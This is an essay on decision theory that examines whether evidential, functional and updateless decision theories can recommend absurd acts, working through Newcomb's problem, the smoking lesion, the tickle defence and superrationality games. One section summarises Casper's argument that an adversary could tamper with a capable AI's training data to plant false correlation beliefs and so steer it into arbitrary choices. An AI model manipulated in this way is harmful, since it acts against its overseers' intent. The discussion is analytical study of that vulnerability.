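# Self-mugging: whether decision theories that respond to correlation can recommend arbitrarily irrational actions

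## The decision theories and what would count as irrational advice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring. Under most decision theories, the agent assigns each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome (its utility), weights each number by a probability, and picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), only an act's effects matter. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent also considers what the act would indicate, even about things it can't affect. The more recent functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) also give weight to some things an act doesn't cause, such as what a distant copy of the agent will do. EDT, FDT and UDT are the main correlation-based decision theories, meaning theories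 on which non-causal dependence between a choice and something else can be a reason to act.

Critics worry that decision theories that respond to correlation can lead an agent to act absurdly. Suppose Ada is about to walk to work. She has somehow come to believe that if she hops the whole way on one foot, each of a million strangers in distant towns is 0.1 percentage points more likely to give a dollar to famine relief today. She knows that her hopping has no effect on the strangers, who will never hear of it, but she takes it as a sign of what they do. Across a million strangers, that comes to 1,000 extra dollars on average. Ada cares more about that money going to famine relief than about a sore ankle, so if she follows EDT, she hops.

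Ada may have her facts wrong, but her reasoning relies on a sound general idea, which is that similar agents tend to choose alike. In some decision problems, an agent who ignores this ends up much poorer.

### Four rules for choosing

Write *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome, U for utility and *x* for everything the agent has observed so far. An EDT agent picks the act that maximises

```
EDT:  Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)      (summing over outcomes o)
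```

The vertical bar means "given". The agent imagines learning that she has done *a*, revises all her beliefs to fit, and asks how good she would then expect the world to be. The evidential correlation between her act and an event is how much learning of the act changes the probability she assigns to the event, whether or not the act causes it.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write EDT and CDT in a form that isolates the disagreement. Split the state of the world into factors K, which lie outside the causal reach of the act, and factors C, which lie within it. Then the two quantities to maximise are

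```
EDT:  Σ P(K | a) · Σ P(C | K, a) · U(K, C, a)
CDT:  Σ P(K)     · Σ P(C | K, a) · U(K, C, a)
```

with the outer sum running over K and the inner one over C. Only the opening term differs. The strangers' donations belong to K, so a CDT agent in Ada's place uses the same probabilities for them whether she hops or walks. All that remains in the comparison is the ankle.

FDT has the same shape as CDT but draws the line between K and C elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which other things in the world may also compute. Their illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet nobody can sensibly imagine one of them correctly showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. An FDT agent therefore chooses as if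 setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure:

```
FDT:  E( U | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )
```

Here E is the expected value, P is the agent's beliefs, and G is a map of what depends on what. The "do" is an instruction to set one variable, recalculate whatever depends on it according to the map, and leave everything else unchanged. Anything linked to the variable only statistically therefore stays the same. If two calculators both happen to be pink, for example, imagining one repainted doesn't change the color of the other. So an FDT agent hops only if her map shows that the strangers' giving depends on her own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares take the map as given, and they describe working out such dependencies from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

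UDT goes back to a 2009 post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and its distinctive move is to drop *x*. The agent judges its options by its prior, the probabilities it starts with before it observes anything, and what it chooses is a policy π, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make:

```
UDT:  Σ P(o | π) · U(o)      (P is the prior)
```

An agent following updateless decision theory finds the best policy, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. Dai's original version chose only a response to the observation at hand, and he changed this in 2010 after noticing a flaw. Suppose someone shows the agent the result of a coin toss and lets it choose $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently after the opposite result. An agent that picks one response at a time can take the $10 because it expects its counterpart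 to do the same. An agent that picks the whole policy takes $20 either way.

UDT is still more a family of theories than a single theory. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions in *Understanding Trust* and ask under what conditions an agent would keep its own properties over time.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99% of the time guessed what she would do and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was one-boxing.

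For an EDT agent, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to the opaque box being full and holds it fixed, because her choice can't change the contents. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. The opaque box is usually empty when she does.

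An FDT agent calculates the same two totals as the EDT agent, but for a different reason. The predictor's guess depends on the decision procedure she is running, so when she compares her choices, she treats the guess as changing with them. A UDT agent has seen no evidence about the opaque box's contents, so its only policies are to take one box or to take both, and it one-boxes too.

With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing as long as the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. Even a very weak correlation can determine what EDT recommends if the stakes correlated with the act are large enough. Ada's strangers are an extreme case of this.

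Philosophers have never agreed on the answer to Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey of the profession by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 31% favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. Most of the others were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

EDT and FDT give different advice when both boxes are transparent. The predictor now fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. An EDT agent who sees both boxes full already knows that the million is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. She would take both boxes for $1,001,000, but a competent predictor would rarely fill the second box for such an agent. An FDT agent takes only the second box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, she compares what her procedure earns if its response to a full second box is to take one box ($990,010,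 assuming that she takes both when the second box is empty) with what it earns if the response is to take both ($11,000). UDT also recommends taking one box, because its prior was fixed before anyone looked in a box. An agent who follows FDT or UDT and sees both boxes full therefore knowingly gives up $1,000.

### A copy in the other cell

The other basic case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The agent and her copy sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each wants money only for herself. Yudkowsky and Soares give these payoffs:

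| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, copy $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

Defecting brings the agent $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so a CDT agent defects. Her copy does too, and they leave with $1,000 each. EDT, FDT and UDT agents reason that both players will make the same choice, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each instead of $1,000. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the copy in place of the predictor. If the other player only resembles the agent, an EDT agent cooperates as long as the chance of a matching choice is above 50.05%, which is also the threshold for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem with the same payoffs.

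FDT has more difficulty when another agent merely resembles the decision-maker, because two slightly different programs are, strictly, two different functions. *Logical counterfactuals are brittle use conditionals* addresses this weakness. It argues that UDT and FDT can use either ordinary conditional probability applied to logical facts or counterfactuals about what follows if a procedure gives a different output, and that only conditional probability reliably leads realistic, imperfect twins to cooperate. The closer FDT and UDT come to using conditional probability, the more they inherit from EDT, including both the cooperation and any foolish advice that comes with it.

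Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar argument in 1983 that did not involve copies. He wrote to a group of friends and colleagues and asked each to send back a C or a D. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version with twenty players. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and sending D gives the sender $5, so each player gets $38 if everyone sends C but only $5 if everyone sends D. Hofstadter argued that players who know each other to be rational, and who have the same information, can expect to reach the same answer, so each should ask which answer is best for all to reach. He called this reasoning superrationality.

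Players may reach the same answer and still act differently if that answer is to randomize. *Acausal trade* describes a game in which each of twenty players may ask for a billion dollars, and a player who asks gets it only if nobody else does. The best shared answer is for each player to ask with a one-in-twenty chance, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody gets the money.

Real people aren't copies, so EDT's recommendation depends on *d*, the amount by which a player's own C raises the probability that each of the others sends C. EDT recommends C over D when 19 × $2 × *d* exceeds $5, which happens when *d* is above about 13%. With a million other players, the threshold drops to 0.00025%. Ada's hopping depends on large numbers in this way, and so does Oesterheld's extension of superrationality to distant agents throughout the universe, a proposal now known as evidential cooperation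 in large worlds (ECL).

### Exploitation, self-mugging and arbitrary advice

Critics of correlation-based theories often treat three complaints as one: that other people can exploit the agent, that the agent can reason its way into a loss without anyone else's involvement, and that the advice is arbitrary because it rests on beliefs that nothing determines. These complaints should be kept separate because they assume different standards for what makes advice bad.

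Exploitation happens when another party gains because the agent's decision rule predictably makes it accept a loss, as judged by the agent's own preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who extracts $1,000 from an EDT agent with a truthful letter, worded so that paying is proof that her house has no termites. The victim wants to keep the money, and would gladly have arranged in advance to be an agent who doesn't pay.

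A loss in one contrived scenario proves little, however. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule of always picking the act that comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who enriches only the people who follow that rule. Every other theory does badly there, but that shouldn't count against them. They propose to count only scenarios in which the agent's fate depends on what she does or would do, and not on how she arrives at it. This filter seems reasonable to methodical critics on either side, but it works against CDT, because Newcomb's problem passes it and CDT agents do badly in Newcomb's problem. More generally, Fullhart argues in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* that a theory can lead its followers to avoidable outcomes that are bad by its own aims without being false. If that is right, a proof that a theory is exploitable counts against it but doesn't refute it.

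"Self-mugging" has no settled definition. The literature often uses "mugging" for cases like counterfactual mugging, where someone asks an agent for money because, had a coin landed the other way, they would have rewarded the agent for being someone who pays. By natural extension, an agent mugs itself when its own decision rule makes it accept a loss for the sake of correlated, counterfactual or merely conceivable cases, even if no one else demands it.

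Isaacs and Levinstein give an example. John's captors have tossed a fair coin, and they will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. A light then flashes once in each of two rounds. After heads it is green with 90% probability, and after tails it is red with 90% probability. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is also red. He then forgets the round, and he knows that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. He now sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged this red light himself, which makes it weaker evidence of tails, and his probability of torture drops to between 50% and 90%. Weighting each red flash he might be looking at by its chance of occurring gives about 87%. If avoiding torture is worth $1,000,000 to him, an EDT agent in his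 position values the improvement at about $33,000 and pays the dollar, even though the coin landed before the first round.

CDT and FDT agents both keep the dollar, so it is hard to dismiss the example as reflecting a prejudice in favour of causation. Its weakest part is the probability theory it assumes. Some philosophers hold that John learns from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept that on this view paying would bring no better news. An EDT agent would then refuse to pay.

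The charge of self-mugging usually rests on loss in the actual world. That standard alone is too harsh, since anyone who insures a house that never burns down has also lost money in the actual world. John's payment is worse than an insurance premium because it does him no good however the coin fell. Counterfactual mugging is an intermediate case. The payer certainly loses money in the actual world, but paying was part of the best policy according to the prior that a UDT agent uses. Whether the payment counts as a loss depends on whether we evaluate it by the agent's current probabilities or by its prior.

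Yudkowsky and Soares object that we can't settle such disputes by asking whether another act would have left the agent better off with everything else held fixed, because each theory has its own view of what to hold fixed. Two-boxing wins by $1,000 if we hold the predictor's guess fixed, but loses by a wide margin if we hold the predictor's reliability fixed instead.

Advice might also count as irrational because it is arbitrary. Nobody is exploiting Ada, and if her belief about the strangers is accurate, she loses nothing by her own standards or in the actual world, because the money does arrive when she hops. The remaining objection is that hopping to work for famine relief seems intuitively absurd, and a slightly different belief would have had her walking backwards. Wolfgang Spohn makes a formal counterpart to this objection, which Yudkowsky and Soares repeat. An EDT agent who is already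 certain what she will do can't condition on doing anything else, so the right starting probabilities can make her do anything at all.

Strange beliefs produce strange conduct under any theory, but this only partly defends the theories that respond to correlation. If Ada thought that hopping *caused* the donations, she would hop under CDT as well, and nobody would blame CDT. However, she could test that causal belief by hopping on randomly chosen days and counting the donations, and there is a well-developed theory of how to infer causes from experiments. FDT's inventors concede that there is no comparable theory yet for the kind of dependence FDT uses. An EDT agent needs the probability of the donations given that someone in exactly her position, having reasoned exactly as she has, decides to hop, and statistics about other people's hopping don't supply it. Whether the charge of arbitrariness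 succeeds therefore depends on what, if anything, constrains an agent's beliefs about what its own choices indicate.

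## How a believed correlation can make any action look best

Ada's hop follows a general recipe. Take any act that costs an agent *c*, and any good outcome, worth V to her, that the act does nothing to bring about. EDT values her prospects at V × P(good | act) − *c* if she acts and at V × P(good | no act) if she doesn't, so it recommends the act whenever

```
V × [ P(good | act) − P(good | no act) ]  >  c
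```

The difference in brackets is the evidential correlation between the act and the outcome. If V is $1,000,000 and *c* is $1,000, any difference above 0.1 percentage points is enough. This is equivalent to the 50.05% accuracy threshold in Newcomb's problem, which has the same stakes. A predictor with that accuracy fills the box for 50.05% of one-boxers and 49.95% of two-boxers, a difference of 0.1 points.

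The act in the inequality can be anything, such as standing on your head or burning a banknote. As long as the agent wants something more than she minds the act, there is a belief under which EDT recommends the act. That belief is consistent with the laws of probability. An agent can give the outcome any probability if she acts and any other if she doesn't, provided that her overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to act. So the charge that EDT can recommend anything is true, but it only matters if a sensible person could hold some of these beliefs.

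Data can't easily rule out a difference as small as 0.1 percentage points. For an outcome that happens about half the time, a survey would need nearly four million people who act, and as many who don't, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual significance level. But to hop, Ada needs some reason to think the correlation runs in one direction, and being unable to rule out a correlation doesn't give her one. She has to average over all the differences she thinks possible, and if she has no idea whether hopping goes with more donations or with fewer, the possibilities cancel out and she walks.

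### The smoking lesion

A common cause could supply such a reason. In the 1950s, as people learned that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* turns this story into a decision problem about Susan, who believes the companies. She values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10. She thinks that smokers have an 80% chance of cancer and non-smokers a 20% chance, entirely because of the gene. The evidential expected value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. EDT seems to recommend that she give up a pleasure she believes is harmless. In terms of the inequality, she loses 1 by abstaining and gains 10 by avoiding cancer, so EDT would favor abstaining if the difference in cancer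 risk were anything above 10 percentage points, and Susan believes it is 60.

CDT recommends that Susan smoke, because smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene. Philosophers call this the smoking lesion problem (in many versions the common cause is a lesion), and almost all of them think she should smoke. But *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a blog post on medical cases of this kind, defends abstaining.

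### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT usually reply that Susan wouldn't regard smoking as bad news. If the gene makes people smoke, it presumably does so by giving them an urge, and Susan can tell whether she has the urge before she decides. Philosophers call the urge a "tickle". Imagine 800 people who fit Susan's beliefs:

| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| **Feel the urge** | 350 people, 315 get cancer (90%) | 50 people, 45 get cancer (90%) |
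| **Feel no urge** | 50 people, 5 get cancer (10%) | 350 people, 35 get cancer (10%) |

Overall, 80% of the smokers and 20% of the non-smokers get cancer. Within each row, however, the rate is the same for smokers and non-smokers. If Susan feels the urge, she already has evidence that she is more likely to get cancer, and smoking is worth −8 to her against −9 for abstaining. If she feels no urge, smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −1. An EDT agent who takes her own urge into account smokes in both cases.

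Another version of the defence relies on the agent's reasons instead of her urges. *Egan and Agents* discusses it using an example from the philosopher Huw Price. Coco loves chocolate and gets migraines, and a pre-migraine state causes people both to get migraines and to eat chocolate. Suppose a migraine has a value of −100 for him, chocolate has a value of 1, and the chance that he is in the pre-migraine state is 90% if he eats and 20% if he abstains. EDT then gives −89 for eating and −20 for abstaining. But the 20% comes from a population in which many people abstained because they didn't want chocolate. Coco does want it, and would abstain only to avoid the bad news. Price and Arif Ahmed argued in 2012 that this puts him in a special subclass of abstainers. He should use all his evidence, including his reason for abstaining, so he can't just adopt the population's figure as his own conditional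 probability. Price and Peter Menzies had already argued in 1993 that an agent's probabilities may differ from an observer's.

Because of this distinction, statistics about other people's hopping give Ada little evidence of what her own decision would indicate. Those people hopped for fun or because they had sprained an ankle, not because they had read that hopping is correlated with donations.

The statistics also don't show that her decision would indicate nothing. Price thinks Coco can't estimate the probability he needs, and should therefore ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate. *Egan and Agents* proposes that he make his best guess but use the same figure for both acts. If he takes the average, 55%, eating scores −54 and abstaining −55. This repair sets the bracket in the inequality to zero whenever the agent knows that her act can't affect the feature. That would certainly stop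 EDT from recommending hopping, but it does so by reintroducing causal considerations, and an agent who applied it to Newcomb's problem would take both boxes.

### How well an agent must know herself

The tickle defence works only if Susan's self-knowledge shrinks the correlation to below *c*/V. Suppose she is right about her own urges 90% of the time and otherwise resembles the people in the table. If she seems to feel the urge, her chance of cancer is about 89% if she smokes and 55% if she doesn't, because abstaining suggests that she misread herself. Avoiding that 34-point increase is worth 3.4 times as much to her as smoking, so she abstains. She would have to be right about 98% of the time before EDT recommended smoking. If avoiding cancer were worth 1,000 times as much as smoking, she would have to be right about 99.98% of the time.

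Some agents may not know their desires at all. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's 2014 book, points out that EDT only requires an agent to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, which she can do without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggests that deliberation would reveal the desire, since someone who becomes confident that she will smoke learns that she wants to. The commentary replies that this comes too late, because smoking is still bad news until she is certain, and by then she has already decided.

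The commentary then adapts the smoking case to such an agent. The gene now causes a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so every carrier smokes. You lack the gene and only mildly enjoy smoking, but you don't know either fact. Abstaining would be excellent news because it would show that you lack the gene, so EDT recommends it. The commentary expresses some doubt that the story is coherent. The story also requires an odd sort of agent, because anyone in your position who worked out the expected values on paper would have to write down how much she likes smoking, which would tell her that she lacks the gene.

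### Casper's reference classes

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, asks whether a highly capable AI system could have a lasting flaw in its decision-making that rarely shows in ordinary use but makes it choose badly in situations an adversary sets up. One candidate is EDT. Casper argues that if an EDT agent believes that a bad choice correlates with a good outcome among agents like itself, perhaps because someone tampered with its training data, that belief could drive it to "arbitrary behavior". The tickle defence would fail if the agent couldn't observe its own urges, or if it believed that the other agents in its reference class used a similar decision procedure.

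It would also fail if the correlation were perfect. Suppose an honest, all-knowing predictor tells Susan that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. Smoking would then prove that she has the lesion, no matter how well she knows her urges, so she abstains. A blackmailer's letter can create the same structure. Casper adds that it doesn't help to require that she still endorse her choice after learning she has made it, because an abstainer would endorse abstaining.

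Casper doesn't construct the misleading data, and doing so is harder than it sounds because population statistics can differ from an agent's own probabilities. Records of agents who acted at random, or for reasons unlike the agent's own, wouldn't be enough. The adversary would have to persuade the agent that others who faced the same choice and reasoned the same way did better when they chose the silly act. An adversary who controls everything the agent learns might manage that.

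The tickle defence can also fail because other agents use a similar procedure, as the copy does in the prisoner's dilemma. This failure is not always a fault. Casper judges a theory by whether an agent would want to commit to it in advance, and cooperating with the copy is correct by that standard.

### Impulses and conclusions

Correlations that come from a shared way of reasoning therefore seem more legitimate than those that come from genes and urges. One argument for treating them differently is that the second kind affects impulsive acts but not deliberate ones.

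Suppose that half the population has the gene, which always causes cancer, and that carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to conclude that they should smoke. One time in five, impulse overrides the conclusion, and then carriers smoke and non-carriers abstain. So 60% of smokers have the gene, but only 40% of abstainers do. With Susan's utilities, that gap is worth 2 units of utility, so an EDT agent who treats her final behaviour as her choice will abstain. But her reasoning determines only her conclusion, and her chance of having the gene is 50% whichever conclusion she reaches. If she treats the conclusion as her choice, she decides to smoke.

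Ahmed gives a similar answer to a case from Bas van Fraassen, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. The agent's real options are trying to smoke and not trying, and trying gives no evidence about the gene.

The argument doesn't cover a gene that shapes how people reason, for instance by attracting them to EDT, because the conclusion itself would then be evidence of the gene. It also doesn't apply to Newcomb's predictor if she predicts by following the agent's reasoning to its end, or to a copy, which reaches its conclusion in the same way as the original. The argument does help Ada. It's hard to see why a stranger's decision to give a dollar should follow the same reasoning as her decision to hop, so she would need a much more specific explanation than a table of statistics.

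Careful deliberation may remove more correlations than defenders of EDT would like. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent who knows her own beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation learns nothing further from her act, even in Newcomb's problem. Brian Skyrms tested this idea with a model in which the agent keeps shifting towards whichever act looks better, and the correlation weakens as she becomes certain of either choice. Many of his agents stop close to one-boxing, at a point where the two acts look equally good.

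In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) lets the correlation keep weakening at that point, on the grounds that the agent can still learn about her own inclinations. Two-boxing then comes to have the higher expected utility, and every agent in the model eventually takes both boxes. Huttegger restricts the result to agents who act with "integrity", meaning that only their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they accept determine what they do. If hidden factors also influence the choice, the correlation can persist.

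The process that lets Susan smoke also leads her to take both boxes, which is awkward for anyone who likes EDT because it recommends one-boxing. To keep the million, an EDT agent needs a reason why deliberation removes the correlation with the gene but not with the predictor. The argument about impulses suggests one, though it requires her to regard her conclusion as still open while she reasons. David Lewis objected to Eells that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best version of each theory. That is reasonable if we want to know which theory is correct, but less so if we want to know what a real agent with imperfect self-knowledge might do.

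### Paying for better news

All of these defences are objections to the agent's beliefs. But John, the prisoner who pays to rig a light that may signal his torture, has no strange beliefs, because his probabilities follow from the description of the device.

Isaacs and Levinstein designed the case to support Lewis's 1981 complaint that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" for managing the news instead of the facts. They think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it. FDT also recommends one-boxing, even though its formula gives no weight to an act's value as news. John's case separates the theories better, because paying has no value except as news, and only EDT recommends it.

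They also fix a weakness in the case, which relies on a disputed view of what John learns from seeing red "now". In the revised version, a second coin decides whether the first flash is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. The 3.3-point gap between a payer's and a non-payer's probability of torture then holds on every major view of such evidence. Given that gap, EDT recommends paying even if he has to pay $1 in both rounds, as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him.

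Half of those who pay face torture, and so do half of those who don't. The payers see more red lights, 1.09 on average instead of 1, so each red light is a slightly weaker sign of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-warning service to add some false alarms so that each warning is less worrying. The usual argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer, counts against EDT here. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because the evidence depends on what John does and not on any urge he feels beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT would probably give different advice if it allowed only choices the agent would still endorse after making them, but they reject that requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

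The case works equally well with other acts. If John had to hop around his cell to rig the light, EDT would recommend hopping, as long as the disutility of hopping was less than 3.3% of the value of avoiding torture. So an EDT agent with sensible beliefs can have reason to do almost anything, but only if someone first connects the act to the evidence she is looking at. John's captors have to build the device and erase his memory, or use a twin who makes the same choices, and such arrangements are rare in ordinary life.

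### Causal beliefs can do the same

CDT satisfies a matching inequality. It replaces the probability of the good outcome given the act with the probability that the outcome *would* occur if the agent acted:

```
V × [ P(good if she were to act) − P(good if she were not to) ]  >  c
```

For any act, there are also causal beliefs that would make it look best. So the mere existence of a belief that would justify an absurd act is no objection to EDT in particular.

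CDT also does badly in some cases. In Andy Egan's example, which *Egan and Agents* discusses, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose success is worth 20 to him, his own death is worth −100, and he thinks he has a 5% chance of being a psychopath. CDT values pressing at 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, so Paul presses, although pressing would be strong evidence that he is about to die. An EDT agent who puts the chance at 90% given that he presses values pressing at −88 and doesn't press.

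Casper describes a game in which a predictor puts a $1 loss in whichever of two boxes she expects the agent to choose and a $3 gain in the other. A CDT agent who thinks both predictions equally likely expects to gain $1 on average, so he plays, and loses $1 every time. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, warns against concluding much from such results, since for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other. Weatherson gives a case with a series of choices where EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

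The remaining difference is in how agents can correct their beliefs. Almost every causal belief that would change a CDT agent's choice could also change an EDT agent's, but the EDT agent can be swayed by beliefs about non-causal correlations as well. Randomised experiments can correct causal beliefs but are of little use for correcting beliefs about non-causal correlations. Ada believes that *deciding* to hop, for her reasons, goes with more giving, and if a coin chose her hopping days, the experiment would not include those decisions. She could record what happens on days when she decides for herself, and with a million strangers to count, she might learn something within weeks. An agent who faces a choice only once, or who always decides it the same way, has no such record.

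## When some of the agents who resemble you are irrational

Correlation-based theories recommend cooperating with similar agents, but people who resemble each other in most ways can make decisions very differently. Some act from habit, some reason badly, and a few do the opposite of what everyone else does. If Ada gives something up because she expects others like her to do the same, such people might seem able to benefit from her sacrifice without giving up anything themselves.

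### A giving game

Suppose Ada and a stranger each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. If both give, each gains 2, and if neither gives, both stay at 0. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent never gives.

The stranger comes from a mixed population. A share *r* reasons as Ada does and makes whatever choice she makes. A share *s* does the opposite of what she does. The rest act from fixed habit, and a fraction *g* of them give. Ada's average results are then

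```
Give:  3 × [ r + (1 − r − s) × g ] − 1
Keep:  3 × [ s + (1 − r − s) × g ]
```

The habitual players contribute the same amount to both lines, so they cancel out. Giving is better when 3(r − s) is more than 1, so r − s must exceed one third. Ada hopped because of the same inequality, with V = 3 and *c* = 1. FDT and UDT agents arrive at the same threshold if the people in *r* and *s* actually run Ada's decision procedure and those in *s* reverse its output.

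Ada's result in a single game depends on whom she meets:

| The stranger | Ada gives | Ada keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons as Ada does | +2 | 0 |
| Does the opposite | −1 | +3 |
| Always gives | +2 | +3 |
| Never gives | −1 | 0 |

If she can tell what the stranger is like, she gives only to someone who reasons as she does, and nobody else can take anything from her. She even gains 3 from a known contrarian. So others can exploit her only if she can't tell what they are like.

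Habitual non-givers can free-ride, though Ada can't. Suppose half the population reasons as she does and the other half never gives. Ada gives and gains 0.5 per game on average, while the non-givers gain 1.5. She still has no better option, because if she kept her money, the people who reason like her would keep theirs, and she would get nothing.

Contrarians can profit only while they are fairly rare. If *r* is 0.6, *s* is 0.2 and the rest never give, Ada averages 0.8 by giving and 0.6 by keeping, so she gives and the contrarians profit. If *s* rises to 0.3, keeping is worth 0.9, so she keeps. The contrarians then give and lose 0.1 per game on average, while agents like Ada profit from their giving.

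People who always give are no threat, although Ada wastes 1 whenever she gives to one of them. Someone who decides by tossing a coin affects her in the same way as an even mix of people who always give and people who never give. A stranger who tries to reason as Ada does but sometimes reaches the opposite conclusion is worth giving to if this happens less than a third of the time.

When there are no contrarians, giving leaves Ada worse off on average than keeping her money would only if she overestimates *r*. Suppose she believes *r* is 0.5 when it is actually 0.2, and everyone else never gives. She expects to gain 0.5 per game but gets 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Everyone who reasons as she does makes the same mistake, and the non-givers collect 0.6 each. If some of the others were habitual givers, she might still make money, but 0.4 less per game than if she had kept hers.

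Free riders can exploit a correlation-based theory this way, so they have a motive to pass themselves off as fellow reasoners. But the exploit depends on the agent having a false belief about other people, and false beliefs can cost a CDT agent money too.

### What the other player has to share

The size of *r* depends on what makes two people's choices correlate. Oesterheld argues that choices correlate through shared reasons, so acting on a reason tells you little about people who don't have that reason or have never thought of it. If Ada gives because her giving would be evidence that others give, only people who take that kind of argument seriously count toward *r*. A stranger who gives out of kindness counts as a habitual giver. In Oesterheld's example, you play Hofstadter's donation game against 19 people who make fun of superrationality whenever they can, and cooperating with them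 seems rather pointless. Oesterheld thinks that alleged refutations of these theories often ignore this restriction, or assume that an EDT agent would ignore it.

The restriction also prevents players from cheating by making exceptions for themselves. A player called Dennis might want to adopt the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" because the exception would benefit him. But another player, Dana, has the same reason to make an exception for herself, so if Dennis defects on these grounds, he has evidence that Dana does too.

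Correlation also depends on what Ada doesn't know. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting how people answer Hofstadter's letter. As Ada hands over her card marked C, he tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will send D. She can now learn almost nothing more about them from her own choice. She can expect $2 if she sends C and $7 if she sends D, so an EDT agent asks for her card back, and obvious free riders can't exploit her. However, if all the players hear such predictions, they all defect and lose the gains from cooperating. They would have done better to bind themselves in advance to ignore the postal worker, which is roughly what UDT recommends.

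We usually know a fair amount about the people around us, and this knowledge is better evidence of what they will do than our own choices are. Oesterheld therefore expects superrationality to matter little between people on Earth.

### Evidence that runs only one way

For any single observer, if learning that Ada gives makes it more likely that Ben gives, then learning that Ben gives makes it more likely that Ada does. But Ada and Ben may know different things. Suppose Ben learns Ada's choice before making his own, and she never learns his. Her choice may still be evidence to her about his, but he already knows what she chose, so his own choice gives him no new evidence about hers.

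Whether Ada then has a reason to give to Ben depends on how he decides. If he copies people he admires, and she is one of them, her giving is excellent evidence that he will give, so she gives and both gain 2. If Ben follows EDT, he keeps his money whatever he has learned about her. Ada can work this out, so she keeps hers too, and she ends up worse off than she would with the less rational Ben who copies.

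With more players, the person Ada helps need not be the person who helps her. Suppose Ada can give only to Ben, Ben only to Cleo, and Cleo only to Ada. Ben can never repay Ada. But if her giving makes it 50 percentage points more likely that Cleo gives, that is worth 1.5 to her, more than the 1 she gives up, so she should give. Oesterheld concludes more generally that this sort of cooperation needs no reciprocity. You can have reason to benefit agents who could never benefit you, because your choice may be evidence about what agents who can benefit you will do.

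So Ada's reason to help Ben is that doing so is evidence that Cleo, who reasons in the same way, helps her, not that Ada is correlated with Ben. If the ring were a line with Ada first, nobody could give her anything, and an EDT agent in her place would keep her money. She also has no reason to include people who plainly never give, because Cleo could leave them out and still help Ada.

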